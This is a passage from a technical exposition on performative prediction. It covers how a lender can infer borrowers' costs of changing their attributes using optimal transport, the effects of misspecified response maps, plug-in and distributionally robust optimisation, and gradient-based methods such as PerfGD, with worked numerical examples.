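To find the potential, the bank needs a measure of how far apart the two transformed distributions are. Optimal transport, the problem of turning one distribution into another as cheaply as possible, provides one. The Wasserstein distance behind ε-sensitivity charges for the distance that probability moves. Bracale and colleagues charge for the squared distance instead, and the lowest total is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, W₂². (This charge is a tool for comparing datasets and has nothing to do with what borrowers pay to change their savings.)

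*An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that, with one attribute, the problem can be solved by sorting both samples and matching their values in order, lowest with lowest. Suppose three borrowers have savings of 1, 2 and 4 before deployment, and the bank later sees 1.5, 2.5 and 4.5. For a quadratic cost, the transformed values are m, 2m and 4m before and 1.5m − 1, 2.5m − 1 and 4.5m − 1 after. Each matched pair differs by 0.5m − 1, so the distance is zero at m = 2, where both lists are 2, 4 and 8.

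With several deployments θ₁, …, θ_K, the transformed distributions should all coincide. The method measures their distances from a common centre μ, called the barycentre, and minimises

W₂²(μ, ∇φ(Z₀)) + Σₖ W₂²(μ, ∇φ(Zₖ) − ∇B_θₖ(Zₖ)),

where Z₀ is a record from before deployment, Zₖ is a record from deployment k, and each transformed record stands for its distribution. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

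1. Hold φ fixed and compute the μ with the smallest total distance to the transformed datasets.
2. Hold μ fixed and choose the convex φ that brings the transformed datasets closest to it.

The method repeats these steps until the estimate stops changing, which can take a long time. In the example with three borrowers, a bank that starts from m = 1 reaches only 1.0075 after one round, because the barycentre depends on the current guess and keeps the next guess close to it. Halving the remaining error takes about 90 rounds, so a loose stopping rule could end the search far from the answer. With only two datasets, the bank can skip the barycentre and minimise the distance between them directly, which gives m = 2 without repeated rounds.

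If a bank has no records from before it used a scoring model, Bracale and colleagues drop the first term and align the deployments with each other, which requires at least two deployments. If average savings are 0.5 higher under θ = 2 than under θ = 1, then (2 − 1)/m = 0.5 and m is again 2. The bank can also subtract θ/m from the savings in any record to recover what they would have been without a model.

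### When a wrong benefit function is harmless

The bank could easily get the benefit wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, says the main limitation of cost-benefit methods is that people's motives are hard to specify. Bracale and colleagues say their method estimates the response map correctly even when the benefit is wrong, although the estimated cost will be wrong too. Whether the response map is correct depends on the kind of mistake.

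Suppose the bank believes that the benefit is 2θx when it is really θx. From the shift of 0.5 at θ = 1, it calculates m = 4 instead of 2. At θ = 2 it then predicts a shift of 4/4 = 1, which is correct. The errors in the benefit and in m cancel, as the errors did when the firm in the hiring market overestimated the wage.

Now suppose the true benefit is θ²x. At θ = 1 this equals θx, so the bank again calculates m = 2 and predicts a shift of 1 at θ = 2, but the actual shift is 4/2 = 2. The bank could not detect this mistake from any number of first-deployment records, because the two benefits are identical at θ = 1.

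An error in how the benefit depends on x falls between these cases. When people move only a little, the shift at x is approximately

B′_θ(x)/φ″(x),

the slope of the benefit divided by the curvature of the potential. If the bank assumes too steep a benefit at some x, it will estimate too much curvature there, and the ratio will still match the observed shift. Scaling the benefit up by some factor then scales the predicted shift by the same factor, as it should.

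The errors no longer cancel when movements are larger. Suppose the true benefit is θx with m = 2, but the bank assumes θx²/2. A potential with φ′(x) = x² + 0.5x fits the data from θ = 1 exactly. At θ = 2, it predicts that someone with savings of 10 will move to 11.02, close to the correct 11. It predicts that someone with savings of 1 will move to 2.19 instead of 2, which overstates the shift by 19 per cent.

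A wrong assumption about the direction of the benefit is easier to detect. If the bank assumes that borrowers want lower savings but their savings rise, no convex potential fits the data, and the transformed datasets remain different however long the algorithm runs.

A second deployment can expose a wrong assumption about how the benefit depends on θ if the bank has records from before either deployment. If it sees that savings rose by 0.5 at θ = 1 and by 2 at θ = 2, no single value of m fits both increases. Without the earlier records, the bank sees only that savings are 1.5 higher under the second model than under the first. It then calculates m = 0.67 and concludes that the first model raised savings by 1.5, three times the true amount, and nothing in the two datasets contradicts this.

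### When the data determine the cost

Even with the right benefit, several potentials may fit. Suppose two candidates have gradients that differ by a function h. In the savings example, both satisfy the first-order condition only if

h(x + 0.5) = h(x)

for every x. Any function that repeats at intervals of 0.5 does this, so φ′(x) = 2x + 0.1 sin(4πx) fits as well as φ′(x) = 2x. The periodic term must be small enough that φ stays convex, which for a sine wave of this period means a coefficient below about 0.16.

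The ambiguity doesn't affect the prediction at θ = 2. The predicted shift is 1 with or without the sine term, because the term repeats exactly twice over that distance. At θ = 0.5, the correct shift is 0.25 for everyone, but with the sine term the predicted shift ranges from 0.16 to 0.34 depending on where a borrower starts. A second deployment at θ = 2 would test how the benefit depends on θ but wouldn't rule out the sine term. A deployment at θ = 1.5 would do both, and only terms that repeat every 0.25 would remain possible.

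The identifiability theorem of Bracale and colleagues generalises this argument. Write T₀(z), T₁(z), …, T_K(z) for the attributes that one person has before deployment and under each of K models, where z now labels the person by their matched, transformed value. The cost is identifiable if and only if every h that satisfies

h(T₀(z)) = h(T₁(z)) = … = h(T_K(z)) for all z

is constant. Without pre-deployment records, T₀ drops out. An error in the estimated gradient therefore goes unnoticed if it is equal at all the places where the same person has been.

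The theorem as printed considers only functions h that are gradients of convex functions. This is too narrow, because the difference between two such gradients need not be the gradient of a convex function. In one dimension, the gradient of a convex function never decreases, and a periodic function that never decreases is constant. The cost in the savings example would therefore count as identifiable under the printed condition, although it is not. The condition gives the correct result there if h can be the gradient of any function.

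A corollary gives a case in which data from before and after a single deployment are enough to infer the cost. The benefit must be strictly concave and have a finite maximum point, such as an ideal level of savings beyond which more savings lower the score. For example, if the benefit is −(x − 10)²/2 and the cost is quadratic with m = 2, someone who starts at 1 moves to 4, someone at 4 moves to 6, and someone at 6 moves to 7.33. An undetected error must be equal at all these points, and the chain converges to 10. Chains from every other starting point also converge to 10, so the error is the same everywhere and doesn't affect the cost.

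This argument links each person to the next, so it needs people who start at every point along the chain. If nobody in the bank's data starts with savings above 3, the chain from 1 stops at 4, and the data only partly determine the potential. A benefit such as θ√x keeps rising, so its chains never meet. Data from any bounded range then leave the potential undetermined in the same way as they do for a linear benefit.

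The bank can remove the periodic terms by assuming a quadratic cost, but it then needs more deployments when there are several attributes. For three attributes, the cost is ½(z′ − z)ᵀM(z′ − z), where the symmetric matrix M has six unknown entries. Under a linear benefit βᵀz, everyone moves by M⁻¹β. Each deployment therefore gives only three equations, and the equations from different deployments are partly redundant, so the bank must deploy three models whose weight vectors β are linearly independent.

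### How many records the method needs

For a potential with a fixed number of parameters γ, and n records from each of two distributions, Bracale and colleagues prove that

E‖γ̂ − γ‖² ≤ K n^(−2/d),

where d is the number of attributes and K is a constant. They assume that attributes lie in a bounded region and that the distance being minimised is strongly convex in the parameters, which already implies that the cost is identifiable.

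The bound on the error itself is the square root of this, so it shrinks as n^(−1/d). Halving the bound takes 2^d times as many records, which is 32 times for five attributes, 1,024 times for ten and about a million times for twenty. The error in the predicted performative risk will usually be proportional to the error in γ, so it should also be of order n^(−1/d), although the paper gives n^(−2/d) for it.

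The rate comes from *Sharp Convergence Rates for Empirical Optimal Transport with Smooth Costs* (Manole and Niles-Weed, 2021), which proves it for five or more dimensions. Manole and Niles-Weed note that with fewer dimensions, the error in an estimated transport cost generally can't shrink faster than n^(−1/2). Bracale and colleagues omit the requirement of five or more dimensions, so their bound is too optimistic for a single attribute, where it implies that the squared error shrinks as n^(−2). In the savings example, m is the reciprocal of the average shift. If savings have a standard deviation of 1 and the bank has 200 records from each period, the standard error of the shift is 0.1. A shift between 0.4 and 0.6 implies an m between 1.67 and 2.5. The squared error in m falls only as 1/n.

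The bound may be too pessimistic when there are many attributes. Manole and Niles-Weed show that no method can estimate the transport cost between arbitrary distributions much faster than the bound implies, but the bank wants the parameters of people's costs, which can be easier to estimate. If the benefit is linear and the cost is quadratic, the bank needs only the average shift in each attribute, and the error in each average falls as 1/√n regardless of the number of attributes.

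A small error in the estimated cost can still greatly reduce accuracy when a model makes accept-or-reject decisions. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) constructs cases in which a classifier that is perfect under the estimated cost does no better than random guessing under the true cost, however small the difference between the two costs.

### Tests on credit data

Bracale and colleagues tested the method on a public credit-scoring dataset, using real records as the data from before deployment and simulating borrowers' responses. In the first tests, borrowers could change only the share of their credit limits that they were using, and the true benefit was |θ|√x. With 200 records from before deployment and 200 from after, the estimate of φ′ was close to the truth when the method assumed the correct benefit, but badly biased when it assumed |θ| log x or |θ|∛x. The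 estimated response map was accurate in all three cases, including for models that were multiples of the deployed one, but it got worse as the multiple grew. Bracale and colleagues attribute this to people moving into regions with few records. In a separate test with the correct benefit, the error in the response map fell as the sample grew from 10 to 200.

All the incorrect benefit functions in these tests were still proportional to |θ|. The tests therefore cover mistakes about how the benefit depends on x, which mostly cancel, but not mistakes such as using θ in place of θ², which don't cancel.

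A test with five simulated attributes gave a similar result. Bracale and colleagues represented the potential with a small neural network constrained to be convex, and averaged the results over eight random seeds. The error in the response map fell as the amount of data grew, whether they assumed the correct square-root benefit or a logarithmic one.

They then used the estimated map to choose a model. Borrowers could change three features (credit use, debt ratio and monthly income), the benefit was linear and the cost was quadratic. The researchers drew classifiers at random around the one that fitted the original data best, collected 250 records under each and 250 from before deployment, and estimated M. As the number of deployed classifiers grew, the plug-in method approached the accuracy of an oracle that knew the true response map. They compared it with three alternatives:

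- *Repeated gradient descent*, a form of retraining, was often worse. It looks for a stable model, not the performative optimum.
- *PerfGD*, which estimates the gradient of the performative risk, sometimes failed to approach the oracle. It assumed that the features were normally distributed, and Bracale and colleagues think this contributed.
- *Least squares*, which fits the shift directly, is the closest comparison, because it also used the correct linear form. The transport method was competitive with it.

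In this last test, everyone moved by the same amount under a given classifier, so comparing averages was enough to estimate M. Optimal transport is more useful when how far people move depends on where they start.

The simulated borrowers maximised the kind of utility that the method assumes. In the single-feature tests, their benefit rose with credit use, so they used more of their limits, whereas a real borrower who wanted to look safe would presumably use less. The results show that the estimator can recover a Bregman response from a few hundred records, but they aren't evidence that real borrowers respond that way.

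### People with different costs, and costs that change

The method assigns the same cost to everyone with the same attributes. In one dimension with a concave benefit, this implies that nobody overtakes anyone else, so matching people by rank recovers the response map. The same-cost assumption can't be tested with two unlinked datasets. Suppose half the borrowers start with savings of 0 and half with 1, and after deployment half have 1 and half have 2. Everyone may have saved one more unit, or those who started at 1 may have found saving impossible and stayed there while those who started at 0 found it easy and moved to 2. With a benefit of θx and quadratic costs, doubling θ would lead to savings of 2 and 3 in the first case and 1 and 4 in the second.

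Linking each person's records from before and after they learn about the rule would settle the matter. In *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure*, Vo, Reddy and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure that would give a bank such records. The bank keeps its rule private until someone has applied. It then gives each rejected applicant at least two recommended changes, along with the chance of approval after making each one, and records what the applicant does before reapplying.

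Vo and colleagues model the cost as αd(x, x′), where d is a known measure of the effort involved and α varies from person to person. An applicant's choice puts limits on that applicant's α. Suppose an applicant has a 20 per cent chance of approval now, and could raise it to 50 per cent with one unit of effort or 80 per cent with three. Choosing the smaller change means α is between 0.15 and 0.3. Applicants with a lower α would choose the larger change, and those with a higher α would do nothing. Vo and colleagues prove that the distribution of α can be recovered from such choices as the sample grows, if log α is normally distributed given the applicant's original attributes. They also assume that applicants consider only the recommended changes.

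Costs may also depend on the model itself. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, give the example of American colleges that made admissions tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand for test preparation fell, and so did its price, while families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. A college's cost estimate from the old rule would have been out of date under the new one. In the savings example, if m were 2/θ instead of a constant 2, the shift would be θ²/2. A benefit of θ²x with m constant at 2 would produce the same shift, so one can't distinguish between the two explanations from data on shifts alone.

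An experimenter who pays people to change their behaviour doesn't have to guess the benefit, because the experimenter sets it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, did this in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, using a smartphone app that recorded their phone use. They offered randomly assigned payments for changes such as making more calls in a week or receiving fewer texts, and estimated quadratic costs from the responses. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and participants changed their texting more than their calling. Average call length was easier to change than how much call length varied.

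## Fitting a parametric map, and what a wrong model costs

In the savings example, where the benefit was linear and the cost quadratic, everyone moved by the same amount, in proportion to θ. A bank can also assume a formula like this without modelling why people move. It then needs to estimate only a few numbers, which it can do with ordinary regression, but the formula may be wrong.

### Location and location-scale maps

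A location map adds a shift proportional to θ to every record:

z = z₀ + μθ,

where z₀ comes from a fixed base distribution. In the savings example μ was 0.5. In general it is a matrix that says how much each model parameter moves each entry of a record.

With a location-scale map, the model can also change the spread of the records. Suppose z has a mean of 10 whatever the forecast θ, but a standard deviation of 0.5θ. The expected squared error is then (10 − θ)² + 0.25θ². Retraining settles at θ = 10, where the risk is 25. The best forecast is θ = 8, where the risk is 20, because a lower forecast reduces the spread of z.

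Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, ask when the performative risk of such maps is convex, so that an optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum. A convex loss doesn't guarantee this. In one of their examples, z always equals εθ and the loss is θ²/2 − θz, so that

PR(θ) = (½ − ε)θ².

Each round of retraining multiplies θ by ε, so θ converges to 0 for any ε between 0.5 and 1. But in this range the performative risk is a downward-opening parabola, and θ = 0 has the highest risk of any model.

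Their general result puts the threshold at ε = γ/(2β), where γ measures how strongly the loss curves in θ and β measures how much its gradient can change per unit change in z. Below the threshold, the performative risk is convex if the map also satisfies a condition they call mixture dominance. It requires that any fixed model's loss on data from deploying the average of two models be no higher than its loss on the pooled data from deploying each of the two separately. Location-scale maps satisfy this condition whenever the loss is convex in z.

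Some location maps give a convex risk no matter how large the shift is. Suppose a forecast of an election margin affects turnout, so that the margin is y = g(x) + μθ plus noise, and the forecaster predicts θx. The error y − θx is then linear in θ, so its square is convex in θ for every μ.

### The two-stage method

For location maps, Miller and colleagues propose estimating the shift first and optimising afterwards:

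1. Draw n models at random from a normal distribution, deploy each one, and collect one record from each deployment.
2. Regress the records on the models by least squares. The slope μ̂ estimates μ.
3. Deploy the model θ = 0 and collect another n records, which contain no shift.
4. For each candidate θ, add μ̂θ to every unshifted record, and choose the candidate with the lowest average loss on the results.

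The last step is pure computation and needs no further deployments. If the model has d parameters and each record has k entries, then with probability 1 − δ the excess risk (the risk of the chosen model minus that of the performative optimum) is at most a constant times

(d + k + log(1/δ))/n + 1/(δn).

Although the error in μ̂ shrinks only as 1/√n, the excess risk shrinks as 1/n. The performative risk is flat at its minimum, so a small error in the chosen model raises the risk by roughly the square of that error.

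When d and k are similar, reaching an excess risk of Δ takes about d/Δ records. Derivative-free methods, which try nearby models and move in whichever direction lowers the risk, take about d²/Δ². For ten parameters and an excess risk of 0.01, the two figures are about 1,000 and 1,000,000 records, ignoring constants.

The guarantee requires the location formula to be exactly right. It also requires a strongly convex performative risk, a smooth loss, a base distribution without heavy tails, and an optimum inside a region the learner knows in advance.

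Each record in the first step comes from a different random model, so n counts deployments as well as records. A bank could do this only if it could show each applicant a different rule. If it has to deploy one rule to everybody, it again needs the zero model plus as many linearly independent rules as the model has parameters, which is ten deployments for a credit model with nine weights.

Miller and colleagues tested the method on a credit-scoring simulator in which borrowers shift their features in proportion to the model's weights. When borrowers responded weakly, the two-stage method needed a few thousand records to converge, while a derivative-free method had not converged after a million. When the response was a million times stronger, which is outside the range the theory covers, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy and the derivative-free method achieved nothing useful.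 But the simulated borrowers followed a location map, so the assumed formula was correct in every test.

### The plug-in bound

Lin and Zrnic study what happens when the formula is wrong. Their protocol generalises the two-stage method to any family of maps D_β with a finite number of parameters β. The learner deploys random models, fits β̂ to the resulting n records, and picks θ̂, the best model under D_β̂. As n grows, β̂ approaches β*, the best fit within the family, but D_β* still differs from the true map if the family doesn't contain it.

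Write PR_β(θ) for the risk that θ would have if D_β were true. The bound uses two errors:

- The misspecification error M is the largest gap between PR_β*(θ) and the true PR(θ) over all models θ. More data don't reduce it.
- The statistical error S is the largest gap between PR_β*(θ) and PR_β̂(θ). It shrinks as n grows.

The theorem states that the excess risk of θ̂ is at most 2(M + S). To prove it, let θ° be the true performative optimum and split the excess risk into three parts:

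PR(θ̂) − PR(θ°) = [PR(θ̂) − PR_β̂(θ̂)] + [PR_β̂(θ̂) − PR_β̂(θ°)] + [PR_β̂(θ°) − PR(θ°)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because θ̂ minimizes the risk under the fitted map. Each of the other two brackets is the difference between the true risk and the fitted risk of a single model. By the triangle inequality through PR_β*, each difference is at most M + S, so the three brackets sum to at most 2(M + S).

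For well-behaved fitting problems, S shrinks roughly as √(b/n), where b is the number of parameters in β. This rate doesn't depend on the number of parameters in the predictive model, whereas the bandit rates get worse as that number grows. But more data doesn't reduce M, so with enough data a method that assumes no formula will do better.

M is small if the family describes most people well. Suppose 90% of borrowers respond as the model predicts and the other 10% respond arbitrarily. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, M is at most 0.1, and the excess risk is at most 0.2 plus the statistical part. These bounds assume that β* describes the 90%, but the other 10% could pull a least-squares fit to everyone's records away from the majority's behavior.

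### A coin with a curved response

Lin and Zrnic illustrate the protocol with a coin whose response to the forecast is curved. Take the true probability of a 1 to be

0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.2θ²,

and suppose the forecaster assumes a straight line, 0.5 + βθ. The forecaster tries forecasts drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and fits β by least squares. With unlimited flips, β̂ tends to

0.1 + 0.2 × E[θ³]/E[θ²] = 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.25.

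Under the fitted line, the best forecast is (1 − β)/(2 − 4β) = 0.75.

| Forecast | How the forecaster arrives at it | Risk according to the fitted line | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.649 | Retraining until stable | 0.224 | 0.228 |
| 0.75 | Optimising under the fitted line | 0.219 | 0.219 |
| 1 | Optimising under the true curve | 0.250 | 0.200 |

The wrong model still gives lower risk than retraining, and achieves about a third of the possible reduction. The largest gap between fitted and true risk is 0.05, at a forecast of 1, so the bound on the excess risk is 0.10. The actual excess is 0.019, the sum of the three bracketed terms in the proof. The first term is 0 because the fitted and true risks are equal at the forecast of 0.75. The second is negative because the fitted risk there is 0.031 lower than at the true optimum. The third is the 0.05 by which the fitted risk exceeds the true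 risk at the true optimum. This gives 0 − 0.031 + 0.05 = 0.019.

The forecaster could not discover this mistake by checking the chosen forecast. The line and the curve cross at 0.75, where both give a probability of 0.6875, so new flips would be consistent with the model. To find the error, the forecaster would have to deploy a forecast near 1, which the model led them to reject. There the line gives a probability of 0.75, but the true probability is 0.8.

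The limit β* also depends on which forecasts the forecaster tries. With forecasts drawn only between 0 and 0.5, where the curve is flatter, the fitted slope tends to 0.175. The forecaster then chooses 0.635, which has a true risk of 0.229, slightly higher than that of retraining. If the family were correct, the choice of forecasts would affect only the speed of learning.

More flips reduce the statistical error, which equals the distance between β̂ and 0.25, but not the misspecification error. With uniform forecasts, the standard error of β̂ is about 0.79/√n. After 250 flips, a typical statistical error is 0.05, as large as the misspecification error. After 25,000 flips, it is 0.005, and almost all the remaining error comes from fitting a straight line.

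### A regression with an assumed cost

In the coin example, the forecaster fitted a formula with the wrong shape to data. In an example from Bracale and colleagues, the formula has the right shape, but the learner assumes the size of the response instead of estimating it.

In a one-dimensional version, x is standard normal before deployment and y equals x plus noise, so the true coefficient is 1. The learner deploys the prediction θx. The benefit and cost have the same form as in the savings example, so everyone raises x by θ/m, where m is again the cost parameter. Their outcomes stay the same. The shift adds θ²/m to every prediction, and the expected squared error, leaving out the noise, is

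(θ − 1)² + (θ²/m)².

If the learner assumes m = 1, the best coefficient solves 2θ³ + θ − 1 = 0, which gives θ = 0.59 and an expected loss of 0.29. If m is really 0.1, people find x ten times easier to change, and everyone's x rises by 5.9 instead of 0.59.

| Coefficient | How the learner chooses it | Loss if m = 1 | Loss if m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always predicting zero | 1 | 1 |
| 0.16 | Assuming m = 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
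| 0.59 | Assuming m = 1 | 0.29 | 12.3 |
| 1 | Ignoring the response | 1 | 100 |

Anticipating the response with the wrong cost is better than ignoring it, but much worse than not predicting at all. The loss grows without limit as m approaches zero. The plug-in bound holds but is loose. For θ between −1 and 1, the assumed and true risks differ by up to 99, so the bound allows an excess of 198, while the actual excess over the best coefficient is 11.5.

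Underestimating the response by a factor of ten leads to a loss of 11.5, while overestimating it by the same factor leads to a loss of only 0.41, because the resulting coefficient is cautious.

This mistake is much easier to detect than the forecaster's. After one deployment at 0.59, the learner would see an average x of 5.9 instead of the 0.59 the model predicted, and could correct m from the difference, as in the methods for learning costs from data. The example also depends on the predictor having no intercept. Everyone's prediction is too high by the same amount, so subtracting a constant would remove all the loss caused by the shift. If people responded by different amounts, a constant would remove only the average error.

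### Experiments with wrong formulas

Lin and Zrnic ran simulations in which they controlled how wrong the formula was, and repeated each simulation ten times. They compared the plug-in method with a derivative-free method and with greedy stochastic gradient descent, a form of retraining that updates the model after each deployment.

In the first set, records had 5 or 10 entries and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The fitted map was linear, while the true shift had a linear part and, in some runs, a quadratic part. The excess risk of the plug-in method fell rapidly towards zero when there was no quadratic part. Adding one did not slow the fall, but the excess risk then levelled off above zero, as the theorem predicts. Retraining quickly reached a suboptimal level and stayed there, and the derivative-free method improved slowly. PerfGD was also slow, because its numerical estimate of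 the gradient was unstable with more than one parameter.

The second set used 5,000 simulated people with five features each. They changed each feature by the amount Δ that maximised θΔ − |Δ|^r/4, where θ is the weight on that feature. The fitted map assumed r = 2, which makes the response proportional to the weight. The true r was 2, 2.5 or 3, and these imply the following responses:

| Weight on the feature | Change if r = 2 | Change if r = 2.5 | Change if r = 3 |
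|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.28 | 1.10 |

With r = 3, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.9 triples the response, whereas the assumed formula multiplies it by nine. A fitted straight line therefore gives a response that is too low for small weights and too high for large ones. The plug-in method again converged quickly, reaching zero excess risk for r = 2 but a suboptimal model for the other values of r.

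A third set of tests used real credit records as the base distribution. Lin and Zrnic drew 1,500 people, each with 17 features, from a dataset of 30,000 and let them change only their education level and payment patterns. The results were similar, although the plug-in method was more accurate than retraining by a smaller margin. The borrowers' responses were still simulated, and the true map in all these tests differed fairly mildly from the assumed one. None of the tests included an error as large as the tenfold one in the regression example.

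### Optimising against a set of maps

A learner who doubts the fitted map can look for a model that does acceptably well under many maps close to it. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, define closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(q/p) over records drawn from q, where p and q are the probabilities that two distributions give to a record. For a coin with a true probability of 0.8 and a modelled probability of 0.75, it is

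0.8 log(0.8/0.75) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.25) = 0.007.

The learner picks a radius ρ and considers every map whose distribution, at each θ, has a KL divergence of at most ρ from the fitted map's distribution. The robust risk of θ is its highest risk under any of these maps, and the learner deploys the model with the lowest robust risk. If the true map is in the set, the deployed model's true risk can't exceed its robust risk.

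Searching over all these maps sounds hopeless, but the robust risk also equals the minimum over a single number t > 0 of

t log E[exp(ℓ(z; θ)/t)] + tρ,

where z comes from the fitted map. The exponential gives extra weight to records with large losses. For a fixed t, finding the best θ is an ordinary plug-in problem with the loss exp(ℓ/t), so the learner can alternate between improving θ and improving t. The learner can also skip ρ and fix t directly, since a smaller t corresponds to a larger radius.

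*Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) develops a parallel theory that also includes a robust version of stability. A robustly stable model has the lowest worst-case risk over distributions close to the one its own deployment produces.

Xue and Sun tested their robust method on credit data with simulated borrowers who could change three of nine features. The fitted map assumed a response strength of 0.5, while the true strength could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The robust method had a lower worst-case risk than the plug-in method when the radius was small or moderate, but a higher one when the radius was large. Its advantage was larger when the range of possible strengths was wider. With a radius of 0.04, it also had a lower classification error at every strength, including 0.5, where the fitted map is correct, so robustness to a wrong map can't be the whole explanation.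 Xue and Sun point out that both methods minimise a smooth substitute for the classification error rather than the error itself.

Another test used too few deployments to identify the map. The learner saw data from the zero model and two others, which showed how two of the nine features responded, and assumed that the other seven didn't respond. The robust method again did better in the worst case when those seven could respond moderately or strongly, but the plug-in method had lower risk when they didn't respond.

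### What robustness doesn't protect against

In the coin example, a radius of about 0.007 is just large enough to include the true curve. The robust forecast is then 0.64, while the plug-in forecast is 0.75. The robust forecast has a lower guaranteed risk (0.241 compared with 0.247) but a higher true risk (0.229 compared with 0.219). The robust method pulls the forecast towards 0.5, where errors in the map don't matter because the squared error is 0.25 whichever way the coin lands. This moves it away from the best forecast, which is above 0.75.

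Robust optimisation protects against choosing a model that does worse than the fitted map predicts, but the forecaster's mistake was to reject a forecast that was better than the map predicted. Xue and Sun bound the excess risk by about √(ρV), where V is the variance of the loss at the true optimum under the fitted map, if the true distribution at the robust model lies within ρ of the fitted one. They overlook the difference between the two errors in their proof, where they treat the fitted and true risks of the true optimum as equal. Without that step, the uncertainty set must also include the true distribution at the true optimum, and the bound becomes roughly 2√(2ρV). For the coin this is 0.10, the same as the plug-in bound.

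In the regression example, robustness increases the true loss. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the radius is 2, robustness raises the coefficient chosen under the assumed m = 1 from 0.59 to about 0.65, and the true loss from 12.3 to about 18. The worst distributions in the set exaggerate errors that are already common under the fitted map. Most of these errors come from noise and from the part of y that a coefficient below 1 fails to predict. A larger coefficient reduces the second kind, but it also provokes a larger response, which the learner has underestimated.

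A learner who suspects that the cost parameter m is wrong can minimise the worst loss over every m between 0.1 and 1. This gives a coefficient of 0.16 and a loss of at most 0.77 over that range. The learner must know which part of the formula is doubtful, whereas a KL set requires only a radius.

### Choosing the radius

A larger radius covers more maps but costs more when the fitted map is nearly right. Xue and Sun offer three ways to choose it:

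- *A list of candidate maps.* The learner writes down the maps that seem possible and looks for the smallest ρ at which the model chosen with that ρ has every listed map within ρ of the fitted one. In the credit test, the distance to the true map fell as ρ grew, so a simple bisection search found the answer. The resulting radius gave close to the best worst-case risk when the range of strengths was wide. In the regression example the distance grows with ρ, because a larger radius leads to a larger coefficient and a larger unexpected response.
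- *A small calibration sample.* The learner computes the robust model for several radii and keeps the one that does best on a few records from the population of interest. In a simulation with a majority group of 80 per cent, Xue and Sun fitted models to 12,500 records without group labels and used 125 labelled records for calibration. They chose the setting with the lowest overall risk among those that kept the minority's risk within 25 per cent of the majority's.
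- *Prior belief.* If a group makes up at least a share w of the population, no record can be more than 1/w times as likely within the group as in the population. The KL divergence between the two is therefore at most log(1/w). For a minority of at least 10 per cent, this gives a radius of 2.3.

Xue and Sun warn that a radius based on prior belief may be too conservative. The value of 2.3 is more than fifty times the radius of 0.04 in their credit test. A calibration sample avoids such extremes, but it has to come from a deployment to reflect people's responses.

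## How much of the map has to be learned

To improve the current model a little, a learner only needs to know how the data would change if the model changed slightly, which is the map's local slope. This avoids the errors of a wrong formula for the whole map, but the learner has to measure the slope again as the model changes.

### The two terms of the gradient

Write p(z; θ) for the probability density of record z when θ is deployed. The performative risk is the integral of ℓ(z; θ)p(z; θ), and θ appears in both factors. The product rule therefore gives two terms:

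∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p(z; θ)], with z ~ D(θ),

where both gradients on the right are with respect to θ. The first term is the ordinary gradient, which the learner can estimate from current data. The second weights each record's loss by how much more common a small change in θ would make that record. For the coin, the two terms are 2(θ − p) and (1 − 2θ)p′.

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, proposed a method called PerfGD (performative gradient descent) that estimates the second term from recent deployments. They assume that the learner knows the family of distributions, such as normal distributions with a fixed spread, but not how the family's parameters, such as the mean, depend on θ. The method works as follows:

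1. Deploy a few models, moving from one to the next by ordinary gradient steps that ignore the second term.
2. Estimate the mean of the data under each model.
3. Regress the changes in the mean on the changes in θ. This requires at least as many recent changes as the model has parameters.
4. Use the resulting slope to compute the second term, take a step along the full gradient, deploy the new model and repeat from step 2.

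In a simulated spam filter, PerfGD's performative risk was about 9 per cent lower than that of repeated gradient descent, which uses only the first term of the gradient. In a simulated regression, PerfGD's risk was less than a tenth of repeated gradient descent's. In both simulations, the data were normally distributed, as PerfGD assumed.

### Noise in the slope

Slopes are hard to measure because the learner has to divide a small difference in the data by a small difference between models. Suppose the forecaster tries 0.5 and 0.6 on the coin whose probability of a 1 is 0.5 + 0.3θ, with 1,000 flips under each. The two probabilities are 0.65 and 0.68, and the difference between the observed shares has a standard error of

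√(0.65 × 0.35/1,000 + 0.68 × 0.32/1,000) = 0.021.

Dividing by 0.1 gives a standard error of 0.21 for a slope of 0.3. The estimate would have the wrong sign about 8 per cent of the time, and at the stable forecast the sign alone determines which way to move the forecast. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 would take about 50,000 flips under each forecast.

Comparing forecasts that are further apart gives a less noisy estimate of the slope. With 1,000 flips each at 0.5 and 1, the standard error is 0.04. But if the response is curved, the comparison no longer measures the slope at 0.5. For the curved coin in the last section, with probability 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.2θ², the slope at 0.5 is 0.3. Comparing 0.5 with 0.6 gives 0.32 on average, and comparing 0.5 with 1 gives 0.4, however many flips the forecaster collects.

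Izzo and colleagues prove a bound on the slope's error with the same two parts, one proportional to the step between models and the other inversely proportional to it. With n records per deployment, the best step and the resulting error both shrink as n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes sixteen times as many records.

PerfGD's steps shrink with the gradient, so it can't keep them at the best size. Near an optimum, the deployed models are almost identical, so the estimated slope is mostly noise. The convergence theorem therefore assumes that the learner stops once the estimated gradient falls below a threshold. It also assumes a single parameter, normally distributed data with fixed variance, and a convex performative risk. Lin and Zrnic reported poor results for PerfGD with more than one parameter, which is consistent with these difficulties.

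### Moving records instead of reweighting them

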